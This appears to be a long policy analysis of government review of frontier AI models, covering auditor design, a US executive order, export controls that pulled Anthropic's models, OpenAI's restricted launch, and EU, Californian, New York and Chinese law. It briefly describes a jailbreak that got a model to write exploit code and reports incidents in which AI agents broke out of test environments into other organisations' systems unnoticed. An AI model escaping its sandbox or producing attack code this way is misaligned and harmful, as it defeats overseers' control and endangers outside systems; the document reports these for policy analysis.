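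Stout opposes the whole approach. Auditors would need licences, access to secrets, and the power to demand information and withdraw certificates, and only the state can provide these. He concludes that such a system would reorganise state oversight without replacing it. It would still divide power, which is why Leicht values it. Officials could not easily slow one release as a favour or a punishment if someone else made the judgement, but they might pressure an auditor whose licence they control.

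### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

Stout also objects that companies would pay the auditors who assess them, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. If companies also choose their auditors, they can look for lenient ones.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Some audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that the auditors didn't take them all. Independent technicians repeated the measurements and found that 29% of audits under the ordinary system had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit.

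For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund, and had technicians recheck a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The same auditors were more honest at these plants than at the ones that hired them directly, so the improvement did not come from choosing better auditors. These plants also polluted less.

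Gujarat already certified its auditors, made them renew their certificates every two years, and limited how long they could work for one plant, but these rules had not kept them honest. Licensing auditors, as Ball proposes, may therefore achieve little if the companies still choose and pay them. In his essay, Ball leaves open who should.

Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan, a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, pay for audits from industry fees, and assign an auditor to each company. But the fees would be optional, so a company that feared an honest auditor could stay out unless customers or the law pressed it to join. Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Miles Brundage told Fortune that insurers and large business customers might start to demand audits. But insurers would care less about a catastrophe too large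 for any policy to cover.

The Indian results may not fully transfer to AI. The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows which mattered most. A technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions in an afternoon, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. Random assignment also helps less when there are only a few qualified auditors, because each will soon have audited every company. Rechecking may be the easiest change to copy. A government institute too small to audit every company could repeat a random fifth of the private auditors' tests without warning.

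Companies have so far promised something closer to the old audit system in Gujarat. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump that calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator at each company that trains frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Desai points out that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore comply by choosing the most lenient auditor available.

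A better alternative, Level 2 audits of ten companies, would cost at least $10 million. That is about as much as CAISI's entire budget but very little for the industry.

### Which objections survive a good design

If a government paid its testers well, published its criteria, had a legal right of access, and set a short deadline for reviews, the objection about capacity would mostly disappear, and those about capture and incumbents would be much weaker. These are arguments against reviewers that are underfunded, secretive or dependent on companies for access, as some reviewers are now.

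Any design for government review would carry some risk of delay and some security risk, but officials can limit both by reviewing only the models that add a new danger, giving defenders early access, and leaving the weights with the company.

Testing would still have limits, and some models would still be beyond a government's reach. Better administration would help less with these problems. They reduce what a review can achieve, but they make it harmful only if people trust the review too much or it drives them to untested models.

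The objection that review gives officials leverage over AI companies is weak if an institute only tests a model and reports what it found, and the rest of the government leaves the release decision to the company. The objection is strong if the government can block releases, because a company can't recover the months it loses, even if good rules can restrain a hostile official. A government that wants the power to block releases should have to show that testing, publicity and liability would not be enough.

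## What happened when the United States began holding back models?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, ten days after President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI. Before those models came back, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Critics call this licensing in practice, which fairly describes what happened in June. It is harder to say whether the description still applies, because the government has kept the rules of its review secret since August.

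### From Mythos to an executive order

Concerns over Claude Mythos Preview led to the order, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). Anthropic had already withheld the model from the public in April, so officials had no need to block it. But another company might soon have a similar model and be less careful with it. From about late April, Anthropic worked with officials on a response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies among those involved.

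On 21 May Trump called off the signing of an earlier version that included a 90-day review. David Sacks, who had left his job as the White House's AI adviser in March, had helped persuade him to do so. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Sacks dropped his opposition once the review was shortened to 30 days. Trump signed the 30-day version on 2 June.

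### What the order provides

Much of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text of Executive Order 14409, is about defending government computers. Section 3 sets up a four-step process for frontier models.

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".
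2. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) and others.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

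The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen but was a mediocre hacker would fall outside it.

The 30 days run only until the developer gives the model to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. A company could follow every step and still keep a model from the public indefinitely.

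No agency is clearly in charge of the process. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share the job of designing it, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted. The Brennan Center notes that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, and that the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI. It also asks what happens if officials and the company still disagree when the 30 days run out, which the order does not address. Since the process is voluntary, the company could apparently go ahead, though it would have to consider how the government might respond.

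The last clause of section 3 gives companies a limited assurance that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials can't use section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing rule, but the clause doesn't stop them from using powers they already have under other laws, and section 5 of the order expressly preserves those powers. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so a company that felt officials had violated the clause couldn't sue over it.

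The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the opposite weakness, that dangerous models could still get through if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days were too short to find the risks. Within two weeks, it was clear the government had another way to deal with such models.

### Three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that were using it to defend their systems. American and British officials had reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank. Anthropic says that testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak.

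At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

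The trigger was a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. They had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how serious this was.

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Fox Business went further, reporting that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

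Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that weaker models could find them too. It tested eight other models on the exploit, and all of them produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anyone with the Amazon report could check this claim, so Anthropic probably didn't invent it. But it only shows that the results in the report were harmless. The same technique might have drawn something worse out of the model if the researchers had kept going, and outsiders can't judge how likely that was without the report.

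Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from the government's own testers. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the people in the Commerce Department who knew most about the safeguards did not think Anthropic had been reckless. However, only Anthropic has reported their opinion, and its statements of 12 and 30 June don't address the claim that it refused an earlier request to fix the flaw.

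Officials may have had another reason to act. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. This is a better argument than the jailbreak because it doesn't depend on how serious a single flaw was. The timing also fits, since the order had given agencies until 2 July to start improving their cyber defences and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

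Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different explanation. In his letter lifting the controls, he cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and deal with security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, DW reports. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, computing power for government research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Some of this formalised what Anthropic was already doing, but the government still ended the dispute with more access than the voluntary agreements had given it.

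### Is a conversation with a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The department had never before used one to cut off access to an AI model, or to cover all foreigners worldwide.

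Export law covers some things that never leave the country. If someone at an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California, the law can treat this as an export to the colleague's home country. The legal question was whether letting someone chat with a model counts as showing them the technology inside it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to the model counts as an export, because a user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as an export. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, which is an odd basis for an order that also covered civilians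 from other countries, such as a Canadian schoolteacher.

The department's best reply is that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the same rules let companies share compiled software with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

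Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government. He calls the legal framework plausible and suggests that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology. That argument would better justify blocking dangerous answers than blocking all foreign use. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

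The courts may never decide whether the order was lawful. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. The power is useful to the government even though its legal basis is doubtful, because a company cannot recover the time it loses. An 18-day suspension uses up 15% of a four-month lead over rivals, even if a judge later finds the order unlawful.

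### OpenAI's limited launch

The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to give GPT-5.6 to only a few approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The same source said that Lutnick, who spoke to Sam Altman on 24 June, wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

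GPT-5.6 launched on 26 June for around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Approving a company's customers would give the government much more power than receiving a list of them.

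OpenAI openly objected, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. It went along because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release. OpenAI judged the model to be below its Critical level for cybersecurity. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete one on its own.

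CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the model went on general release two days later. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how to release their models.

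The broad launch came 13 days after the limited one, a short delay for most customers. The testing may have been worth the delay, but outsiders can't tell because neither the company nor the government has published what the extra tests found.

### The August framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials presented it to a few companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings.

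They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. This may be broader than the order, which used hacking ability as its only criterion. During a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

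Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they were considering whether to end the exemption for open models. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), some companies that missed the briefings may not volunteer, because they know too little about what they would be joining.

GPT-6 Astra was the first major model that OpenAI released after the framework was ready. OpenAI considered it much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 and rated it Critical. The company chose to delay the launch for more safety testing, and on 3 September gave the model to a limited set of organisations, with most paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, describes the company's own precautions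 at length and does not mention a government review. A review may well have taken place, but outsiders have no list of the models that officials have reviewed, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework itself was still secret.

Little public evidence shows how officials used the framework through December. Companies released new models every few weeks during the autumn, so the reviews can't have delayed every model for long. The reviews may still have changed some of those models, or the order in which customers got them.

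### Did companies need permission?

The government relied on different powers at different times, and the companies' freedom to refuse varied with them.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal authority | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | None needed | It was Anthropic's own decision |
| By 12 June | Officials ask Anthropic to pause Fable 5 | None cited | Yes, and officials say it did |
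| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law, in a new and disputed use | No, unless a court stepped in |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the White House's request | None cited | Legally, yes |
| August | Officials complete the review framework | Executive Order 14409, which invokes no specific statute | Legally, yes |
| September | White House asks companies to keep new models from Britain's institute | None made public | Apparently, yes |

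Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that these steps amount to licensing. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The export controls on Anthropic serve as an implicit threat to anyone who ignores a request. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving a new model to one political party as a "trusted partner" just before an election and refusing it to the other. Nothing suggests this has happened, but the order doesn't prohibit it.

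Dean Ball predicted early in June that the voluntary programme would be involuntary in practice, and wrote in *What Should Be Done* that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, including the officials who would grant it. That makes the system worse than ordinary licensing, in which an applicant can at least read the rules. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) similarly warned that secret testing rules could become as prescriptive as a licence.

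The White House replies that the whole process is voluntary and that the order "bars" mandatory licensing. But the clause only stops section 3 from authorising licensing, rather than banning it altogether. Conner also overstates what the order promised when he calls the controls on Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of it. The Commerce Department imposed them under a separate power that the order had left unchanged.

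In Anthropic's case, "licensing" is almost literally correct. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreigner use two named models. Because it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, it also needed a licence to offer those models to the public.

OpenAI's reasons for accepting limits on GPT-5.6 are less clear. Conner thinks it agreed after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. This probably played some part, as the request became public less than two weeks after the letter. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so it might have accepted some limits anyway.

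Since August, no company is known to have released a covered model against the government's wishes, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did. The release of Astra suggests that a dangerous ability doesn't by itself keep a model off the market. But the White House's September request interrupted AISI's access to new models, although no law is known to have required the companies to comply. This is the best public evidence that a White House request still works much like an order. What happened to Anthropic in June was licensing in practice, and it is plausible but unproven that what has happened since is too.

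### The case for acting

Some of the government's critics concede that it may need to act against a dangerous model. Conner accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Two days before the letter arrived, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing. He also wanted governments to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic repeated in its protest that the government should have this power if a law set out a fair and transparent process.

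The main argument for letting officials act first and explain later is speed. Anthropic had just made Fable available to hundreds of millions of people. If someone finds a way past a model's safeguards, criminals can start using it the same day, while a hospital may take weeks to update its software. Officials may know which systems are exposed, or which foreign hackers are already trying to exploit them, but be unable to tell the company. And a company that launched its most important product three days ago has a strong incentive to consider a flaw minor. When officials have to choose quickly on poor evidence, a mistaken suspension costs money and causes inconvenience, but a mistaken delay may do much more harm.

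This is a good argument for a short emergency pause followed by an explanation from officials, but a weaker one for the letter they sent, which had no end date and gave no details. Months after the emergency ended, officials still have not fully explained the letter to the public.

A narrower response might also have been enough. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government uses blunt tools because it has no standard way to evaluate a security problem and no proportionate remedies. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests are right, but perhaps high on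 the third, since by Anthropic's account it took little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic devised this scale after a dispute in which it had much at stake, so someone else should probably set the scores that trigger a suspension.

### When the tester can also punish

CAISI belongs to the department that took Anthropic's models off the market, so a company that shows CAISI a weakness is showing it to an organisation that can stop its sales. Lutnick was personally involved in the restrictions on both companies. Many regulators, including bank supervisors, both examine companies and restrict them, but they usually work under published rules, so a bank that reports a problem has some idea of what will happen next.

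Without such rules, companies may become less open. A company could stop inviting outsiders to attack its models, limit what they can report, or fix flaws without telling anyone. So far the visible effect has been the opposite, since Anthropic offered the government more access after the dispute, though it did so while trying to get its products back. A better test is whether companies volunteer awkward findings when they are under no pressure, but outsiders would rarely learn if they had stopped.

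The threat extends to people who report flaws. Amazon's spokesperson told Fox Business that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Amazon's report is more credible because the company had a large investment in Anthropic to protect. The next report might come from a company that would profit from a rival's suspension. CEPA complains that, within a day of a corporate complaint, the government disabled a model it had already reviewed. If officials are willing to do this, they need a quick way to check the complaint first, ideally by having CAISI reproduce the result.

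A punishment is also hard to trust when the government has a quarrel with the company. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February over limits on the military use of its models. Rozenshtein notes that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export controls, and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. This looks like retaliation, but officials say they asked Anthropic to act before they ordered it to. They also restricted OpenAI's next model, though more gently, because it was about as capable as Anthropic's. The government may have treated Anthropic more harshly because it refused a request and OpenAI didn't.

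The administration had published no criteria, so it couldn't point to a rule it would have applied to any company, and Anthropic couldn't show that it had met one. Clear criteria would have protected both the government's reputation and Anthropic's business.

### Can companies share unreleased models with Britain?

The order doesn't mention foreign testers. If AISI counts as a "trusted partner", a company following the framework would give it a covered model only after the American government had finished its own review, up to 30 days later. This is close to what the White House asked for in September. If AISI is not a trusted partner, the order's text neither protects nor forbids its access.

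The secret framework may be more specific. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Britain did not respond to questions about this, and the European Union declined to comment. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unanswered whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

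Companies have been able to share models with Britain again since the White House reversed its request, but this access depends on the American government's current attitude. Letters like the one of 12 June threaten AISI more than the framework does, because that letter covered all foreigners and made no exception for allied governments. While it was in force, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let British officials test Fable, even though they had helped test it before its release.

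Other governments noticed how suddenly this could happen. Countries that depend on American models for cyber defence now have to plan for losing them at short notice. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that the order may be only the beginning of governments treating AI development as a security matter. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that international cooperation on AI can't start without the United States and its companies, and that American unpredictability makes it harder.

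## What can a law require that a voluntary agreement cannot?

A law can make a company show officials a model that it would rather keep private, and punish the company for refusing or lying. It can also limit officials' power by listing what they may demand and letting the company challenge them in court. Anthropic lacked these protections for its models in June 2026, when a letter led to their removal from the market.

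A law can require companies to give the government access to a model or to get approval before releasing it, but so far few laws do much of either for frontier models. The European Union can demand access to a model, but mostly after it is on sale. China requires companies to get approval before they launch a chatbot, but its review mainly checks what the chatbot says. California and New York mainly require companies to disclose information. Neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a law on frontier AI safety.

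### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). A common estimate of the operations used in training is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

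A company can make this calculation before training starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The company may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

The company must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary agreement could include all of these duties. What it could not include is the set of powers in Articles 91 to 93, which apply whether or not the company likes them:

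- The Commission can demand documents and information.
- It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model and even its source code. It has to give reasons, and can use this power only if the documents were not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk.
- It can require the company to fix a problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

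Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the limit is €900 million. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access or supplying false information, so a company can't avoid a fine by withholding evidence.

The Act does not require a licence, so a company can put a model on sale before the Commission has examined it. The Act's coverage of internal use is also doubtful. Its preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product offered to others and do not affect people's rights. A company might claim this exemption for a model that only helps to build the next one, though the Commission could reply that building the next model is essential to selling it.

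### The duty to bring in outsiders

The Act does not require anyone outside the company to test a model before release. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer. It is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. Most of the leading Western developers signed its safety chapter, but Meta refused.

Signatories promise to test their most powerful models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. A company can skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. This should seldom cover a new flagship, since companies build flagships to be more capable than any earlier model. The second is when the company looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none.

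The second exception could remove much of the rule's effect, because qualified evaluators are scarce and many are busy. The Code expects a company without outside evaluators to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the company makes that decision. The company also chooses any outside evaluators, an arrangement that worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat.

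Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model's risks by the day of release, though they sometimes get 15 more business days to finish it. The Office may therefore not start reading the report until the model is released. Still, the Office gets evidence that the company might not have volunteered, and a false statement in the report could lead to a fine.

### The first investigations

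The incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, may be the first case in which these powers are used against a frontier lab. In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information, according to *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing their replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month.

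It is unclear whether the Act covers the agents' escape into Hugging Face's live systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, whereas the companies meant to keep their agents inside a test environment. The escape therefore fits neither exempt testing nor real-world testing well.

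The Commission has better arguments if any of the models involved were already on sale in some form, because the duty to manage risk then continues for as long as the model is on the market. It could also ask about reporting, since the Code says a company should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of becoming aware of it. That deadline would not have helped at first with Anthropic's incidents, because the company's staff hadn't noticed them.

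If the companies win on the research exemption, Europe's law will have a large gap where some of the worst incidents have occurred. The law would still have gotten both companies to answer questions from an official who could fine them for lying, which a voluntary system could not guarantee.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can still release the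 model if it discloses this.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must regularly send the same office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the EU does not clearly require. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

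The duty to follow a published framework is the cleverest part of SB 53, because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal one. But companies write the frameworks themselves, and the law does not make a vague one more specific. They can also change a framework if they publish the new version with an explanation. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for a frontier lab. It is about 0.003% of revenue for a company that makes $30 billion, and the EU could fine the same company roughly 900 times as much.

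New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three states' laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

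California and New York considered going further than the disclosure laws they ended up with. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor had that provision removed before the bill became law.

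The effect of SB 53 now depends largely on how California officials use it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the state's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. The state could, for example, compare what a company published with what its incident reports reveal, and sue if the two don't match. Without this kind of enforcement, the law will mostly produce documents that nobody checks.

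### Approval in China

China requires security assessments of generative AI services that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes any general chatbot. The company tests its own service or hires someone else to test it, then submits the results. Officials also test the chatbot themselves by asking it questions before they approve it.

The technical standard for these assessments is unusually precise. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones. The limit on refusing legitimate questions is sensible, because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass easily.

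A pass mark of 90% may be good enough for offensive remarks, but it would be far too low for instructions on making a pathogen, where one usable answer in a thousand is too many. The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they leave out models that a company uses in its own research and do little to control weights that people abroad can download and run.

China has shown that a state can examine hundreds of chatbots before launch without destroying its AI industry, but not that this kind of examination finds the dangers that AISI and CAISI look for.

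| What a law might compel | Voluntary agreement (AISI, CAISI) | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | China's 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Only if the company agrees | The Commission can demand it, with reasons | No | Officials can question a chatbot before approving it |
| Outside testing | Only if the company agrees | By experts whom the Commission appoints; the Code adds evaluators, with exceptions | No, but companies disclose how far they used it | By officials |
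| Evidence before release | Whatever the two sides arrange | Risk report by the day of release, under the Code | Public report by the day of release | Security assessment, in advance |
| Incident reports | Whatever the two sides arrange | "Without undue delay" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Under general cybersecurity rules |
| Power to stop a release | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model | None | Can refuse approval |
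| Appeal | Nothing to appeal against | EU courts | State courts, which decide on penalties | Weak in practice |

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would go beyond disclosure, and none has passed.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to compulsory government testing. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over what it requested, including code and weights. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill would require companies to have their models tested, but the models would not have to pass. Compulsory participation would close the biggest gap in CAISI's arrangements without giving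 officials a veto over every model.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was still a discussion draft in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes it as combining transparency, independent audits and security testing, with the same threshold of 10²⁶. The narrower AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, would require evaluation before deployment, but it targets discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it would do little about cyberattacks or weapons.

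Other proposals are not yet bills. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government's standards agency, nuclear laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a public scale of hazard levels within six months. Each level would come with required safeguards, as biosafety levels do for laboratories that handle germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards. This would address the complaint that companies define their own danger levels, but six months is very little time for so many agencies to agree. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for a law in October (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

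Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. Bills from the old Congress will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that Democrats could push a bill through but that the White House might not welcome it. President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A law that makes testing compulsory before 2029 will therefore probably need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

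### Four questions for any review

De Mooy accepts that a government can reasonably review powerful models before release, but she objects that the American review depends on officials' discretion. She suggests judging any review system by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could answer some basic questions about it, four of which concern how the review treats companies.

| Question | EU AI Act | American review under Executive Order 14409 |
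|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | A published figure, which the company can contest, or designation under published criteria | A score on a classified benchmark, with the final decision left to the director of the NSA |
| How long can the review last, and what happens then? | No wait before release, but no fixed end to an investigation | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, with no stated outcome when time runs out |
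| Who gets early access? | The company decides | The company and the government choose, without published criteria |
| What can a company do about a wrong decision? | Reply to the Commission's findings, then go to court | The order provides no appeal |

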